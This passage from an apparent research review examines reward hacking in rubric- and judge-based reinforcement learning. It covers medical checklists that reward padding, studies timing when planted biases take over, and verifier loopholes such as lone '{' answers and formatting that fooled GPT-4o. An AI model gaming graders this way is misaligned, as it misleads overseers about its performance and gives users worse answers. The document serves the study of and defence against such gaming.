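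The policy improved on the criteria for including something, which carried most of the weight. It met 27.6% of them before training and 42.5% afterwards, while the rate for the other kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, increased most. The policy met 25.6% of the criteria for including them before training and 60.4% afterwards. The stock caveats that annoyed users of early chat models can therefore return when a checklist rewards them on many prompts.

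Average answer length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters in this run. It grew more with the weak grader, to 4.1 times the original length. The strong-grader policy's answers to HealthBench prompts were measured at more checkpoints. Their length rose from 2,067 characters at the start to 2,692 at step 75, 3,126 at step 225 and 3,444 at the end. Growth slowed over time, with almost half of it coming in the first 75 steps.

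As the policy met more of the criteria that called for including something, its answers to the same prompt contained more claims and more false claims. The share of claims that were false barely correlated with the share of these criteria met, so the policy apparently made more errors mainly because it made more claims.

However, the judges without a checklist were told to pay special attention to false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, so they weren't neutral about length. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) show in *Eat Your Precision* how much such instructions can matter. They trained several policies from the same starting model on the same medical dataset. One, whose answers averaged 6,748 characters, beat the starting model in 20.7% of comparisons under Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions and in 88.6% under a different set. The evidence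 that training made answers longer and less focused is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made them worse overall.

### Appropriateness falls as coverage rises

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measures the harm with criteria that physicians wrote. Its researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 300 steps on RubricHub's medical prompts, using a weighted sum as the reward. They scored its answers on HealthBench in two ways, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. Coverage is the usual HealthBench score, based on criteria specific to each conversation. Appropriateness measures whether the answer suits the user's situation, using separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether a referral to emergency care is clear.

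Averaged over three runs, training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. The full text of one test prompt was "My baby has a fever." The trained 4B policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria for that prompt. One of those criteria is that a referral should not be so wordy that it could distract the user from seeking care.

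Most of the fall in appropriateness came early. In a repeat of the experiment with more frequent checkpoints, it dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps, then to 23.8 by step 300. In Mahmoud and colleagues' weak-grader run, the usual HealthBench score was still improving at step 200. Someone who followed only that score might therefore stop training long after most of the drop in appropriateness.

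Appropriateness scores fell under all three judges, but by different amounts. The fall was 28 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge but only 8 with Doubao-lite, a model from the same family as the training grader. GPT-5.6-luna gave lower scores throughout, falling from 33.7 before training to 14.4 after it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched physicians' verdicts nearly as well as physicians matched one another, although it did worse on criteria about complex responses.

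Accuracy on tests of medical knowledge can also fall while coverage improves. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, it fell from 65.2% to 62.6% in the main 4B runs. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a sharper contrast in another group's rubric training of Qwen3-32B, where the score on the harder part of HealthBench rose from 9.5 to 33.2 while the score on a multiple-choice medical test fell from 22.4 to 17.6.

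### What a weighted sum pays for

In a weighted sum, each criterion met adds a fixed amount to the reward, however hard it is to meet. If correctly deciding whether a patient needs emergency care has the same weight as reminding them to drink water, the policy can raise its reward more easily by adding the reminder, which takes far less medical judgment.

Meeting several easy criteria can make up for missing a critical one. Suppose three criteria concern urgency: the correct decision (weight 10), the reason for it (5) and where to go (5). Four others concern home care, with a weight of 5 each. Answer A meets only the three urgency criteria and scores 20. Answer B gets the decision wrong but meets the other six criteria and scores 30.

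| Answer | Weighted sum | Each group counts only if complete |
|---|---|---|
| A: correct decision, no home care | 20/40 = 0.50 | 20/40 = 0.50 |
| B: wrong decision, everything else | 30/40 = 0.75 | 20/40 = 0.50 |

Under the sum, B scores much higher than A. If a group counts only when the answer meets every criterion in it, B loses all credit for urgency and ties with A. Grouping also strengthens the incentive to correct the decision, because correcting it adds 0.50 to B's reward, compared with 0.25 under the sum.

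*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* looked for this incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and measuring how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points under the sum. Removing the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9, no more than the change caused by a harmless paraphrase. An answer could therefore score higher after losing its main recommendation and gaining a medical term.

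When the researchers grouped the same criteria, naming an item no longer earned any points, but removing the key advice still lowered the score by only 0.8 points. The untrained answers may already have failed the groups that contained this advice, leaving little credit to lose. The criteria may also not have required the advice clearly enough. Grouping removed a reward for superficial additions, but this test doesn't show that it made the critical decision matter more to the score.

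### What grouping the criteria changed

The researchers' own method, ProRubric, uses a language model to sort each checklist into two to five groups before training. In a medical case, the groups might cover ruling out emergencies, further tests and what the patient should do next. The model rewrites each group as one description and adds a failure clause, which is a condition, such as delaying urgent care, under which an answer gets no credit for that group. The grader then gives one verdict per group.

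The researchers also tested simpler changes. In one run, they grouped the original criteria without rewriting them, and in another, the grader read the original checklist and gave one overall score, as Gunjal and colleagues had done. Other runs kept the summed score but shortened the maximum answer length, changed the weights or added a KL penalty. The table shows results for the 4B model.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
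|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Sum, critical criteria weighted more | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Sum, strong KL penalty (β = 0.04) | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Original criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
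| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Grouping the original criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness and raised coverage. Using one overall score, without any grouping or rewriting, recovered slightly more and did as well as ProRubric. A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group reached 36.3. The common element seems to be that the grader no longer scored each criterion separately, and in medicine it made little difference what replaced that scoring.

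Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly more appropriate, so length accompanied the harm but was not its main cause. ProRubric's answers were much longer than those from the run with the halved limit, yet scored almost ten points higher. When the ordinary and ProRubric policies were both limited to 2,048 tokens, a judge without a checklist preferred ProRubric in 83% of the medical comparisons that had a clear winner.

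These tests don't completely rule out length as a factor. The shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the original model's, and capping length doesn't change what the sum rewards. In further tests, adding useful but unrequested material to answers made them fail a redundancy criterion more often.

The strong KL penalty brought length and appropriateness most of the way back, but only by preventing most of the learning. With a weaker penalty (β = 0.01), the sum still produced answers of 12,300 characters with an appropriateness of 27.9, while ProRubric produced answers of 4,900 characters with an appropriateness of 48.0 and a coverage of 30.5. The penalty was much more useful when the reward gave less credit for additions.

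None of these reinforcement learning runs preserved the original model's appropriateness, but supervised fine-tuning did better. The researchers fine-tuned the same model on ready-made answers from RubricHub, each chosen as the best of six by its checklist score. Appropriateness rose to 66.3 and the usual HealthBench score was about the same as ProRubric's, but MedQA accuracy fell by 5.7 points. The checklists were apparently still useful for choosing training examples, even though optimizing for them as a reward did harm.

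### Missing criteria or the way they are added

Mahmoud and colleagues blame the decline on checklists that leave out important failures. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it mainly to summing the criteria scores, because grouping the same criteria, with the same wording, improved appropriateness. But an experiment in its appendix supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation about equally well.

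The researchers added one criterion to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. With the weighted sum unchanged, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, about as much as it did from grouping the original criteria. Adding the criterion to ProRubric raised its score from 36.8 to 43.1. Each change recovered part of the loss, and together they recovered about 60%.

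This test of missing criteria isn't perfectly fair. The researchers acknowledge that the added criterion covers nearly the same thing as the physician criteria used to measure appropriateness, so some improvement was to be expected. Still, if summing the criteria were the whole problem, adding another one should have helped very little.

The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed credit for formatting and duplicates, and penalized needless tests, but appropriateness didn't improve. This result fits poorly with the theory that easy-to-meet criteria crowd out critical ones. The labels for critical criteria may have been poor, or the policy may not have been able to meet those criteria often enough to learn from the higher reward.

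Experiments by Ryu and colleagues suggest that when criteria are added for qualities a checklist leaves out, their weight also matters. When the checklist scores were combined in an ordinary sum, the policy's answers grew from 2,432 to 9,195 characters. Under Mahmoud and colleagues' judge instructions, they beat the original model's answers in only 3.1% of comparisons. Adding two general criteria, that every part of the answer be necessary and every claim correct, raised this to only 4.3%. Two more items on a long checklist may count for too little. In the other study, the criterion on scope had as much weight as an average ProRubric group, or between a fifth and half of the original checklist's total.

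Ryu and colleagues then gave unnecessary and false content a much larger role in the reward. They divided each answer into sentences and defined precision P as the share that were both necessary and correct. Recall R is the usual weighted share of criteria met. Their reward, FORK, combines the two in a harmonic mean:

reward = 2PR / (P + R)

If recall is 0.8 and precision is 0.25, the ordinary average is 0.53 but the harmonic mean is only 0.38, so a policy can't make up for a lot of padding by meeting a few more criteria. With this reward, answers averaged 3,533 characters and won 68.0% of comparisons.

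An ordinary average of precision and recall also prevented padding. It produced slightly higher precision than the harmonic mean (55.3% against 53.2%) but lower recall (26.2% against 32.5%). Adding scores therefore doesn't always lead to padded answers. It lets a policy trade one quality for another, and which one it gives up depends partly on their weights and how hard each is to achieve.

Other proposals limit this trade more directly. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero when an answer fails an essential criterion, so meeting optional criteria can't make up for it. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) uses a graph of the dependencies between criteria to calculate the reward. Both methods still depend on the checklist including the criteria that matter. On the present evidence, missing criteria and scoring criteria separately both contribute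 to the harm, and correcting only one leaves much of it.

### Why writing improved

The same kind of reward had different effects on different tasks. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also trained separate policies for science, general dialogue and writing. It scored 200 answers in each domain on four general criteria: answering the main request first, fitting the user's context, avoiding redundancy and separating established claims from uncertain ones. The table gives the change in this score during training, on a 100-point scale. The last two columns show how much two kinds of additions to the untrained model's answers raised the weighted-sum reward.

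| Domain | Change with weighted sum | Change with ProRubric | Reward for naming an item | Reward for adding unrequested substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

Medical checklists reward merely mentioning an item much more than the other checklists do, which may be why the medical answers suffered most. Many science criteria require a derivation or a specific result, so naming a term seldom helps. The science policy had to add real content, but judges disagreed about whether this improved its answers. Among comparisons with a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model almost every time, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the original 90% of the time. For DeepSeek, the greater completeness seems to have outweighed the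 extra length.

In dialogue, grouping the original criteria recovered essentially all of the loss, but in science, neither grouping them nor using one overall score recovered more than 3.2 of the 11.2 points. ProRubric recovered 7.5 points in science. Rewriting each science criterion separately didn't recover that much either, so the improvement seems to have required both new wording and grouping. The science checklists were also much shorter, averaging 7.5 criteria compared with 27 to 32 elsewhere, so the effect of the subject can't be separated from that of the checklist's form.

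The writing result is the hardest to explain. The writing checklists rewarded extra material almost as much as the medical ones did, yet the trained policy scored higher, and both judges preferred it in nearly every comparison with a clear winner. The researchers suggest that a writing policy may work new material into the text instead of adding it at the end, but they found no clear difference in reward when they inserted similar amounts of material in each position. Another possibility is that the original model's stories and essays were underdeveloped, so extra detail often improved them. The same amount of extra detail can get in the way when a parent asks about a baby's fever and needs to decide quickly.

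## Runs built to time the moment a bias takes over

The medical checklists rewarded length, disclaimers and passing mentions together, so those runs can't show when any single habit took over. Two experiments from 2026 made that moment measurable by establishing the bias in advance. One added a bonus of known size for a chosen feature. The other measured which worthless answers a judge accepts, then taught the policy to give those answers at known rates before reinforcement learning began.

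### A clean score plus a known bonus

Wang and colleagues, whose definition of onset combines a reward gap with prevalence, call their training environment CHERRL. Two judges read every answer. One grades it against a rubric on a scale from 0 to 1, which gives the clean score. The other checks only for the planted feature. The policy's reward is

reward = clean score + α · b

Here b is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. In the main runs α was 0.5, so the feature was worth half as much as a perfect rubric score. The clean score also serves as the reference score. It comes from a model with its own biases, but on a sample of answers it differed by only 0.095 on average from the scores that two of the researchers gave.

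The four planted features were certain words, blessing phrases, self-praise (telling the reader that the answer met the request) and a three-part format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO in eight settings, pairing each feature with each of two datasets: VerInstruct, a set of instructions with checkable constraints, and HealthBench's medical conversations. The favored words were forms of "empower" on one dataset and closings with "feel free" on the other.

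To date the onset, they tracked the reward gap, which is the average reward minus the average clean score. The feature adds exactly 0.5 to an answer's reward, so a gap of 0.10 means that 20% of answers have the feature. They also measured prevalence among answers with a reward of at least 0.99. An answer with the feature needs a clean score of only 0.49 to enter that group, while any other answer needs 0.99. The twelve pairs of thresholds combine a gap of 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12 with a prevalence of 15%, 20%, 25% or 30%. The table gives the most frequent onset and, in brackets, the range across all twelve pairs.

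| Dataset | Planted feature | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Set format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 |

In four of the six runs, the onset step varies by at most 14 steps across all the threshold pairs. In the format run it varies by 142 steps, so a single onset step is not very informative. Blessing phrases on VerInstruct and the set format on HealthBench never reached onset.

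Self-praise took over last on both datasets and hurt performance the most. Training on the clean score alone raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while the self-praise run ended at 36.1. The runs with favored words and blessing phrases ended at 44.4 and 43.2. On a separate test of instruction following, the self-praise policy trained on VerInstruct scored 23.7, compared with 27.3 for the other two planted features and 33.3 for the clean run.

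### The odds ratio between a feature and success

Wang and colleagues suggest that a feature takes over early when it tends to appear in answers that also do the task well. They took the answers from the first 60 steps and counted a clean score above 0.5 as a success. The odds of a feature are the number of answers with it divided by the number without it. The odds ratio divides the odds among successful answers by the odds among failed ones. Here is an invented example with 1,000 answers:

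| Answers | With self-praise | Without self-praise | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 successful | 20 | 380 | 0.053 |
| 600 failed | 60 | 540 | 0.111 |

The odds ratio is 0.053/0.111, or 0.47. A ratio below 1 means that the feature is less common among successes than among failures, so rewarding success works against the feature. If the ratio were above 1, rewarding success would make the feature more common.

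Within each dataset, the feature with the higher ratio always took over earlier. A random order would produce this result one time in 36. The pattern is weaker across datasets, where "empower" had the highest ratio but only the third-earliest onset.

The odds ratio also seems too weak to explain such long delays. In the invented example, 25% of answers with self-praise succeed, compared with 41% of the others. Even if success were worth a full point, answers with self-praise would lose an average of 0.16 points from their lower success rate and gain 0.5 for the self-praise, a net gain of 0.34. A feature unrelated to success would gain 0.5. By the covariance rule, self-praise should grow about two-thirds as fast as such a feature at the same prevalence. In the actual runs, its onset came four to seven times later than the earliest feature's on the same dataset. Self-praise may also have been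 rarer at the start, which the odds ratio doesn't measure.

Runs with other bonus sizes give further reason for doubt. The researchers repeated two settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0.

| Setting | Bonus | Onset | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Odds ratio, first 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, certain words | 0.3 | 133 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| HealthBench, certain words | 0.5 | 91 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
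| HealthBench, certain words | 1.0 | 70 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| VerInstruct, set format | 0.3 | 316 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| VerInstruct, set format | 0.5 | 301 | 0.86 | 1.01 |
| VerInstruct, set format | 1.0 | 262 | 0.95 | 1.07 |

Wang and colleagues say that the feature with the lower ratio took longer to emerge at every bonus size. In their results, the opposite is true at bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, where the favored words had the lower ratio and emerged much earlier. With ratios from the first 30 steps, the same is true at all three bonus sizes. This comparison is across datasets, so it doesn't refute the link within each one. But the ratio for the favored words also varied between 0.79 and 0.91 from run to run, a large shift compared with many of the differences it is supposed to explain.

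### Growth after onset

In five of the six runs, prevalence rose by at least 40 percentage points in the 100 steps after onset. With the standard bonus, the prevalence of the favored words on HealthBench rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. The format on VerInstruct took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. Measured in log-odds, the words spread about 25 times as fast.

The researchers attribute the slow growth to difficulty. When they asked the untrained model to produce each feature, it succeeded 100% of the time with the words, 99% with blessing phrases, 95% with self-praise and only 66% with the format. Difficulty may be part of the reason, but a model that succeeds with the format 66% of the time when asked could still use it far more often than 30% of the time.

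The format also spread at nearly the same speed regardless of the bonus size. With bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, it reached 20% at steps 171, 171 and 169, and 30% at steps 311, 311 and 312. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards, which reduces the effect of scale, but more than tripling the bonus should still have made some difference if it was driving this growth. The clean score may have favored structured answers by itself. Knowing how common the format was in a run without a bonus would help settle this, but Wang and colleagues give only benchmark scores for that run.

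The onset rule could explain why the format's onset still moved from step 316 to step 262. The reward gap reaches 0.08 when 27% of answers have the feature if the bonus is 0.3, but when only 8% do if the bonus is 1.0. If the researchers kept the same gap thresholds, a larger bonus would produce an earlier onset even if the feature grew no faster. On HealthBench, though, the favored words did grow sooner with a larger bonus, reaching 20% at step 139 with a bonus of 0.3, step 93 with 0.5 and step 80 with 1.0.

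### Dating the onset from training logs

Developers of an ordinary model have no clean score to compare with the reward, so Wang and colleagues built an agent that estimates the onset from data a developer would have, namely the prompts, rubrics, answers, step numbers and total scores. The agent compares early and late answers, guesses which habit has grown, counts how often it appears at several steps, and then searches more closely around the point where the count rises.

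When the agent ran on Qwen3.5-plus, its estimates were off by a total of 120 steps across the six runs. Its estimate for the format run was off by 82 steps, though it still fell within the wide range of possible onsets. The other estimates were off by 4 to 16 steps. General-purpose coding agents also found a bias in every run, but their total errors were 198 to 420 steps. A simpler monitor, which read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, missed the bias in three of the six runs, and showing it the scores didn't help.

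On HealthBench, the agent dated the rise of blessing phrases to step 75, only seven steps late, but wrongly described the habit as padding with commentary. A developer who acted on that description might correct the wrong part of the judge. All six runs contained a takeover, so the test doesn't show how often the agent would report one in a run that had none.

Other researchers look for warning signs before the behavior becomes common. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a score, based on direct probes of the model, that passed its threshold around step 124, about 40 steps before sustained exploitation began. In EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators*, trends at early checkpoints correctly predicted in every case which coding exploits would emerge. But the models learned the exploits from examples rather than through reinforcement learning, and EleutherAI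 warns that the test mostly required distinguishing models trained on exploits from models that weren't.

### Judges that accept empty answers

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used flaws that real judges already have instead of inventing a bonus. The judges accept or reject a policy's answer to a math problem by comparing it with the reference answer. Some accept answers with no mathematics in them, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". The researchers tested each of 14 such patterns on 471 problems with seven judges. The judge R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B accepted "{" on 63% of problems, while xVerify-0.5B-I accepted no pattern on more than 0.4%.

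The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, wrote these patterns on its own in only 19 of 174,760 answers. The researchers therefore took 2,000 of its correct answers, replaced some with examples of the patterns, and fine-tuned it on the result. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these shares among the patterns across three starting policies, so that a pattern's frequency would not depend on how readily judges accepted it.

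They then did 36 GRPO runs of 300 steps each, including three controls with no planted patterns. The judge's verdict was the only reward, and the researchers used a hidden rule to check which answers were really correct. Every ten steps, they sampled 200 answers to test problems. They counted a pattern as exploited once the share of answers that used it to fool the judge had risen by at least five percentage points at two consecutive checks. This happened in 12 of the 36 runs.

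### Exposure and the length of the wait

A pattern can spread only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues call the product of these two rates, multiplied by the number of answers per step, the pattern's exposure:

exposure = answers per step × share with the pattern × share of those accepted

Each step used 256 answers. If 2.5% of them consist of "{" and the judge accepts 69% of those, the exposure is about 4.4 accepted answers per step.

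In all 12 runs with exploitation, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure before training. The pattern that the judge accepted most readily came first in only six of these runs, and the one the policy produced most often came first in only two. A judge's overall accuracy predicted exploitation poorly. R1-Distill-Verifier was more accurate on ordinary answers than the model it was built from (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted "{" far more often. On hard problems, the policy exploited R1-Distill-Verifier in all three runs and the original model in one.

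Exposure had a less clear advantage in predicting whether the policy would exploit a pattern at all. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, exposure had an AUROC of 0.974, compared with 0.937 for the acceptance rate alone.

Exposure also predicted the timing. The onset step t and the exposure x roughly followed

log t = 5.64 − 1.03 · log x

where log is the natural logarithm. The step is therefore almost inversely proportional to exposure. At 2 accepted answers per step, the formula predicts an onset around step 138. At 10, it predicts step 26. Multiplying each step by its exposure gives about 270 accepted answers in both cases. The actual totals before onset ranged from 234 to 804. A total can be well above 270 because a pattern becomes more common as the policy collects rewards for it. The formula is also only approximate. Its 90% range runs from step 74 to step 258 in the first example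 and from step 14 to step 49 in the second.

The policy exploited no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 in these runs, but lower exposures aren't necessarily safe. At an exposure of 1, the formula predicts onset at step 281, almost the end of a run, so the policy might have exploited some of the less exposed patterns in longer runs.

To test the formula, the researchers recorded predictions for six new runs. In each run they planted only two patterns, which together appeared in 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose each pair so that exposure pointed to one pattern and either frequency alone or acceptance alone pointed to the other.

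| Pattern with higher exposure | Other pattern | Predicted onset | Actual onset | Later takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim of analysis (3.33) | Empty promise of a proof (1.35) | 82 | 60 | None |
| False claim of analysis (3.37) | Empty promise of a proof (0.89) | 81 | 50 | Step 70 |
| "{" (4.33) | "Thought process:" (1.46) | 62 | 40 | Step 50 |
| "{" (4.55) | "Thought process:" (1.24) | 59 | 40 | Step 170 |
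| Empty promise of a proof (3.23) | Fake system notice (1.43) | 84 | 60 | None |
| Empty promise of a proof (3.66) | Fake system notice (1.55) | 74 | 50 | None |

The numbers in brackets are exposures. The pattern with the higher exposure came first in all six runs. Each onset fell within the predicted range, but all six came early, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step. The winning patterns needed about as many rewards as those in the main runs but received them faster. The formula may therefore need refitting for a new starting policy, even when exposure still ranks the patterns correctly.

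In four repeated runs, the researchers added a rule that rejected one pattern known to be a loophole. When the rule blocked the pattern that had originally come first, the policy began exploiting another only 10 or 20 steps later than the original onset. Exposure predicted which pattern would take over under the new rule in three of the four runs.

### Why exploitation came only on hard prompts

Lyu and colleagues compared twelve pairs of training runs that differed only in the difficulty of the problems. One policy in each pair trained on hard problems, which the original model solved once or twice in eight attempts, and the other on easy ones, which it solved five to seven times. In seven pairs, only the policy trained on hard problems exploited a pattern, and in no pair did only the policy trained on easy problems do so.

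GRPO's group normalization offers an explanation, because an answer's advantage depends on how the rest of its group scored. If the judge accepts a share q of eight answers, each accepted answer has an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

An answer has an advantage of 2.47 when it is the only one in its group that the judge accepts, but 0.72 when the judge accepts five. An empty answer that the judge wrongly accepts on a hard prompt is often the only accepted answer in its group, so the update makes it much more probable. In the first ten steps, accepted exploits had about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard prompts as on easy ones.

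To grow, a pattern also has to be accepted more often than the policy's other answers. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems and about 64% of answers to easy ones, but they accepted empty patterns about equally often on both. An answer of "{" with a 63% chance of acceptance is far above average on a hard problem and slightly below average on an easy one. GRPO should make it more common on hard problems and leave it roughly unchanged on easy ones, however large its exposure.

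The researchers tested this reasoning with a second score, which multiplies a pattern's frequency by its expected advantage. Its AUROC was 0.993, and most of the improvement over exposure came from the easy problems. It also accounts for a failure of exposure in the blocking experiment, where exposure favored a fake system notice that the judge accepted 30% of the time. The judge already accepted 26% of the policy's ordinary answers, so the notice had almost no advantage and didn't spread. However, the hard and easy problems came from different mixes of sources, so they may differ in relevant ways other than difficulty.

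### Patterns that take over later

In three of the six runs with two planted patterns, one pattern spread first, but the other had replaced it by step 300. The later pattern's exposure before training was only 0.89 to 1.46, well below the level at which any pattern spread first.

The group average explains this as well. In the runs with both patterns, the judge accepted "{" 69% of the time and "Thought process:" 86% of the time. The average acceptance rate was about 21% at the start, so both patterns did much better than average, and "{" spread first because it was about four times as common. Once "{" filled most of each group, the average approached 69%. "Thought process:" still earned an above-average reward, so it began to displace "{".

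In six of the study's runs, a later pattern took over from an earlier one, and in all six the judge accepted the later pattern more often. But a pattern can take over only if the policy still produces it occasionally. In the first run in the table, the judge accepted the promise of a proof 90% of the time and the false claim of analysis 61% of the time. The false claim stayed dominant because the promise of a proof had disappeared from the policy's answers before its higher acceptance rate could reinforce it.

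A developer who records only when the first habit appears would miss such replacements. A habit can also decline even though the judge hasn't changed and the answers haven't improved, because the policy has shifted to another that earns more reward.

### Comparing the two accounts of timing

The two studies measure different parts of the same process. Under the covariance rule, a feature's early growth depends on its prevalence multiplied by the score advantage of answers that have it. The odds ratio reflects the score advantage but not prevalence. Exposure includes prevalence but not how well the other answers score, which the expected-advantage score adds. In CHERRL, nearly every answer with the planted feature earns the bonus, so exposure would amount to the feature's starting prevalence. Wang and colleagues don't report that figure alongside the odds ratios, so readers can't test which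 account better predicts their onsets.

*Countdown-Code* provides further evidence that starting prevalence matters. It kept the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and varied the share that contained cheating. In all three small models it tested, cheating took hold later during reinforcement learning when that share was 5% than when it was 10% or 20%.

It is less certain that the wait before a bias takes over is always inversely proportional to frequency. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes runs in which a 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a hidden reward for using one particular word.

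| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |

"Copper" was 25 times rarer than "forgotten" but took only about four times as long to take over. The log-odds of "midnight" and "forgotten" rose by about 0.23 per step, close to the steady growth assumed in the simplest arithmetic. The log-odds rose more slowly for "copper", at 0.13, and "Tuesday", at 0.06. Rare words therefore took longer than steady growth would predict, but much less time than if it were inversely proportional to starting share. The starting shares of the three rarest words are rough estimates, because they correspond to only one, two and three occurrences in 640 stories.

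Prime Intellect found a different effect of difficulty in a separate set of runs, in which the model wrote short texts that had to pass several checks and earned a hidden reward for using the word "silver". The word appeared in half of the answers by step 38 when the task was almost impossible and by step 47 when it was trivial. It took 58 and 77 steps at two intermediate difficulties, where the model could gradually improve at the task.

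The form of the reward probably explains the contrast with Lyu and colleagues' easy problems. Their judges only accept or reject, so an empty answer can't score higher than a correct one. Prime Intellect instead added the hidden reward to the task reward, as CHERRL does with its bonus. When they all pass the task, only the rewarded word makes the answers' scores differ, and GRPO's normalization magnifies that difference. A judge that gives extra points for style could therefore encourage it most strongly on prompts where the policy has little left to learn.

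The order of prompts can also affect the timing. Deng and colleagues found that coding models started cheating earlier when training began with the easiest problems than under many other orderings, possibly because the hard problems then come together at the end, where few correct answers compete with the cheating. When the researchers used a simulator to help choose the order, the average time before cheating began nearly doubled.

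Their repeated runs also show that the onset from a single run establishes little. They ran each of eight training recipes ten times. When they used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of the other five, the error averaged 24%. Wang and colleagues report only one run per setting, so the order of two onsets as close as steps 68 and 91 could easily change in a repeat. The gap between those two and step 460 is much harder to attribute to chance. Lyu and colleagues have more runs, but their 33 main runs with planted patterns start from only three fine-tuned policies.

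Both studies also used small policies, and the researchers chose the features beforehand. In the main runs by Lyu and colleagues, about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples contained the planted patterns, far more than a developer would probably include by accident. Similar patterns also arise without planting. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a policy that increasingly claimed to have satisfied its rubric, even when the required explanation was missing.

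An accidental takeover can be just as abrupt. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen3-4B's accuracy on factual questions, as judged by GPT-4o, jumped from about 5% to about 95% near step 400. Only 6.7% of the answers GPT-4o accepted contained the reference answer. The policy had learned a style that the judge accepted, with headers, bullets, bold text and the phrase "Key context:". No other model or reward mix in the experiments showed such a jump. Measuring exposure before training could have warned of this jump only if someone had thought to test that style.
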